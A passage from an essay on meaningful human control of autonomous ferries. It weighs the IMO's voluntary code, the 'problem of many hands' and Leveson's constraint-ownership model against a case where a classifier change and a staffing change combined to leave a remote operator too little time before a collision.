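The IMO's voluntary code covers only cargo ships, but it is a useful standard for judging the ferry case. The full text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), sets strict requirements for control at the console. Crew or remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before taking over. The override should be simple, immediate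 and independent of the system it controls. The ferry company would not meet the requirement for time and information, even though its override worked.

Under the code, a company should reassess its plan of operations whenever it changes the hardware, software, operation or management of a ship or its shore centre. If the original assumptions no longer hold, it should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. The code's example is a shore centre that has approval for operators to control one ship and then adds a second. Under these rules, the new classifier and the move to three ferries would each have called for a review. The code also lists STPA among its references for risk assessment, and it states that remote operators should take part in testing systems in realistic scenarios.

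Under the code, the master remains responsible for the ship. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at a time, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over. If anyone is on board, the master should be too. If this rule applied unchanged to passenger ferries, each ferry carrying people would need its own master on board, so the shore operator could not be the master of all three. Extending the code to ferries would therefore require deciding whether passengers can travel without a master on board.

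There is time to settle this. The IMO plans to set up a working group in December 2026 to organise a trial period for the code, and expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030. Until then, countries can ignore the code, and those that follow it will have to decide for themselves how much time is "ample".

### If everyone has some control, does anyone?

Political theorists use the term "the problem of many hands" for the worry about spreading control too widely. If a supplier, a manager, a regulator and an operator each control part of a ferry service, each can expect another to deal with a danger and blame another afterwards. The 737 MAX gives this worry some support. A test pilot knew how long a response could take, engineers knew how powerful the software had become, and FAA staff decided what went into the manual, but nobody put these facts together in time. The shipping news site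 gCaptain reports that the IMO's review of its rules found similar unresolved questions about autonomous ships, including the master's legal role, the duties of remote operators and liability.

Under Leveson's model, control can be divided without becoming vague if each constraint has a named owner. An auditor can then check whether that person has the goal, means, model of the system and feedback needed to enforce it. In the ferry company, nobody owned the rule that operators must know how early the alarm sounds, and the manager who owned the staffing limit received no feedback about it. The company can correct both of these faults in how it divided control.

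However, when constraints interact, naming one owner for each is not enough, and someone also has to be responsible for the combination. Suppose finding the right ferry on the screen takes 10 of the 60 seconds the operator needs. With the old classifier, an operator watching three ferries would have had 70 seconds and needed 60. With the new classifier, an operator watching one ferry would have had 50 seconds and needed 50. Each change could pass its own review, but together they left the operator 10 seconds short and led to the collision.

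The master should not have to answer for the software and the staffing if they cannot choose them. That would create another moral crumple zone, like the one around the operator in the Tempe crash. A better choice is the manager who would approve changes to both to meet the tracing condition, as long as they can also suspend the service. That manager still needs an operator for unforeseen dangers, but the operator depends more on the company. A well-run company can control a foreseen danger with an automatic stop and nobody at the console, while even an excellent operator has little control if the company has left them too little time to respond.

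A ferry company can test how well it shares control by running a drill. It could ask the supplier to send notice of an invented change that makes the classifier detect kayaks 60 metres later, then time how long it takes for the operators on shift to hear about it and for someone to decide whether the ferries should slow down. If the notice gets lost, or if everyone who reads it assumes the decision is someone else's, then nobody in the company has the control they are supposed to share.
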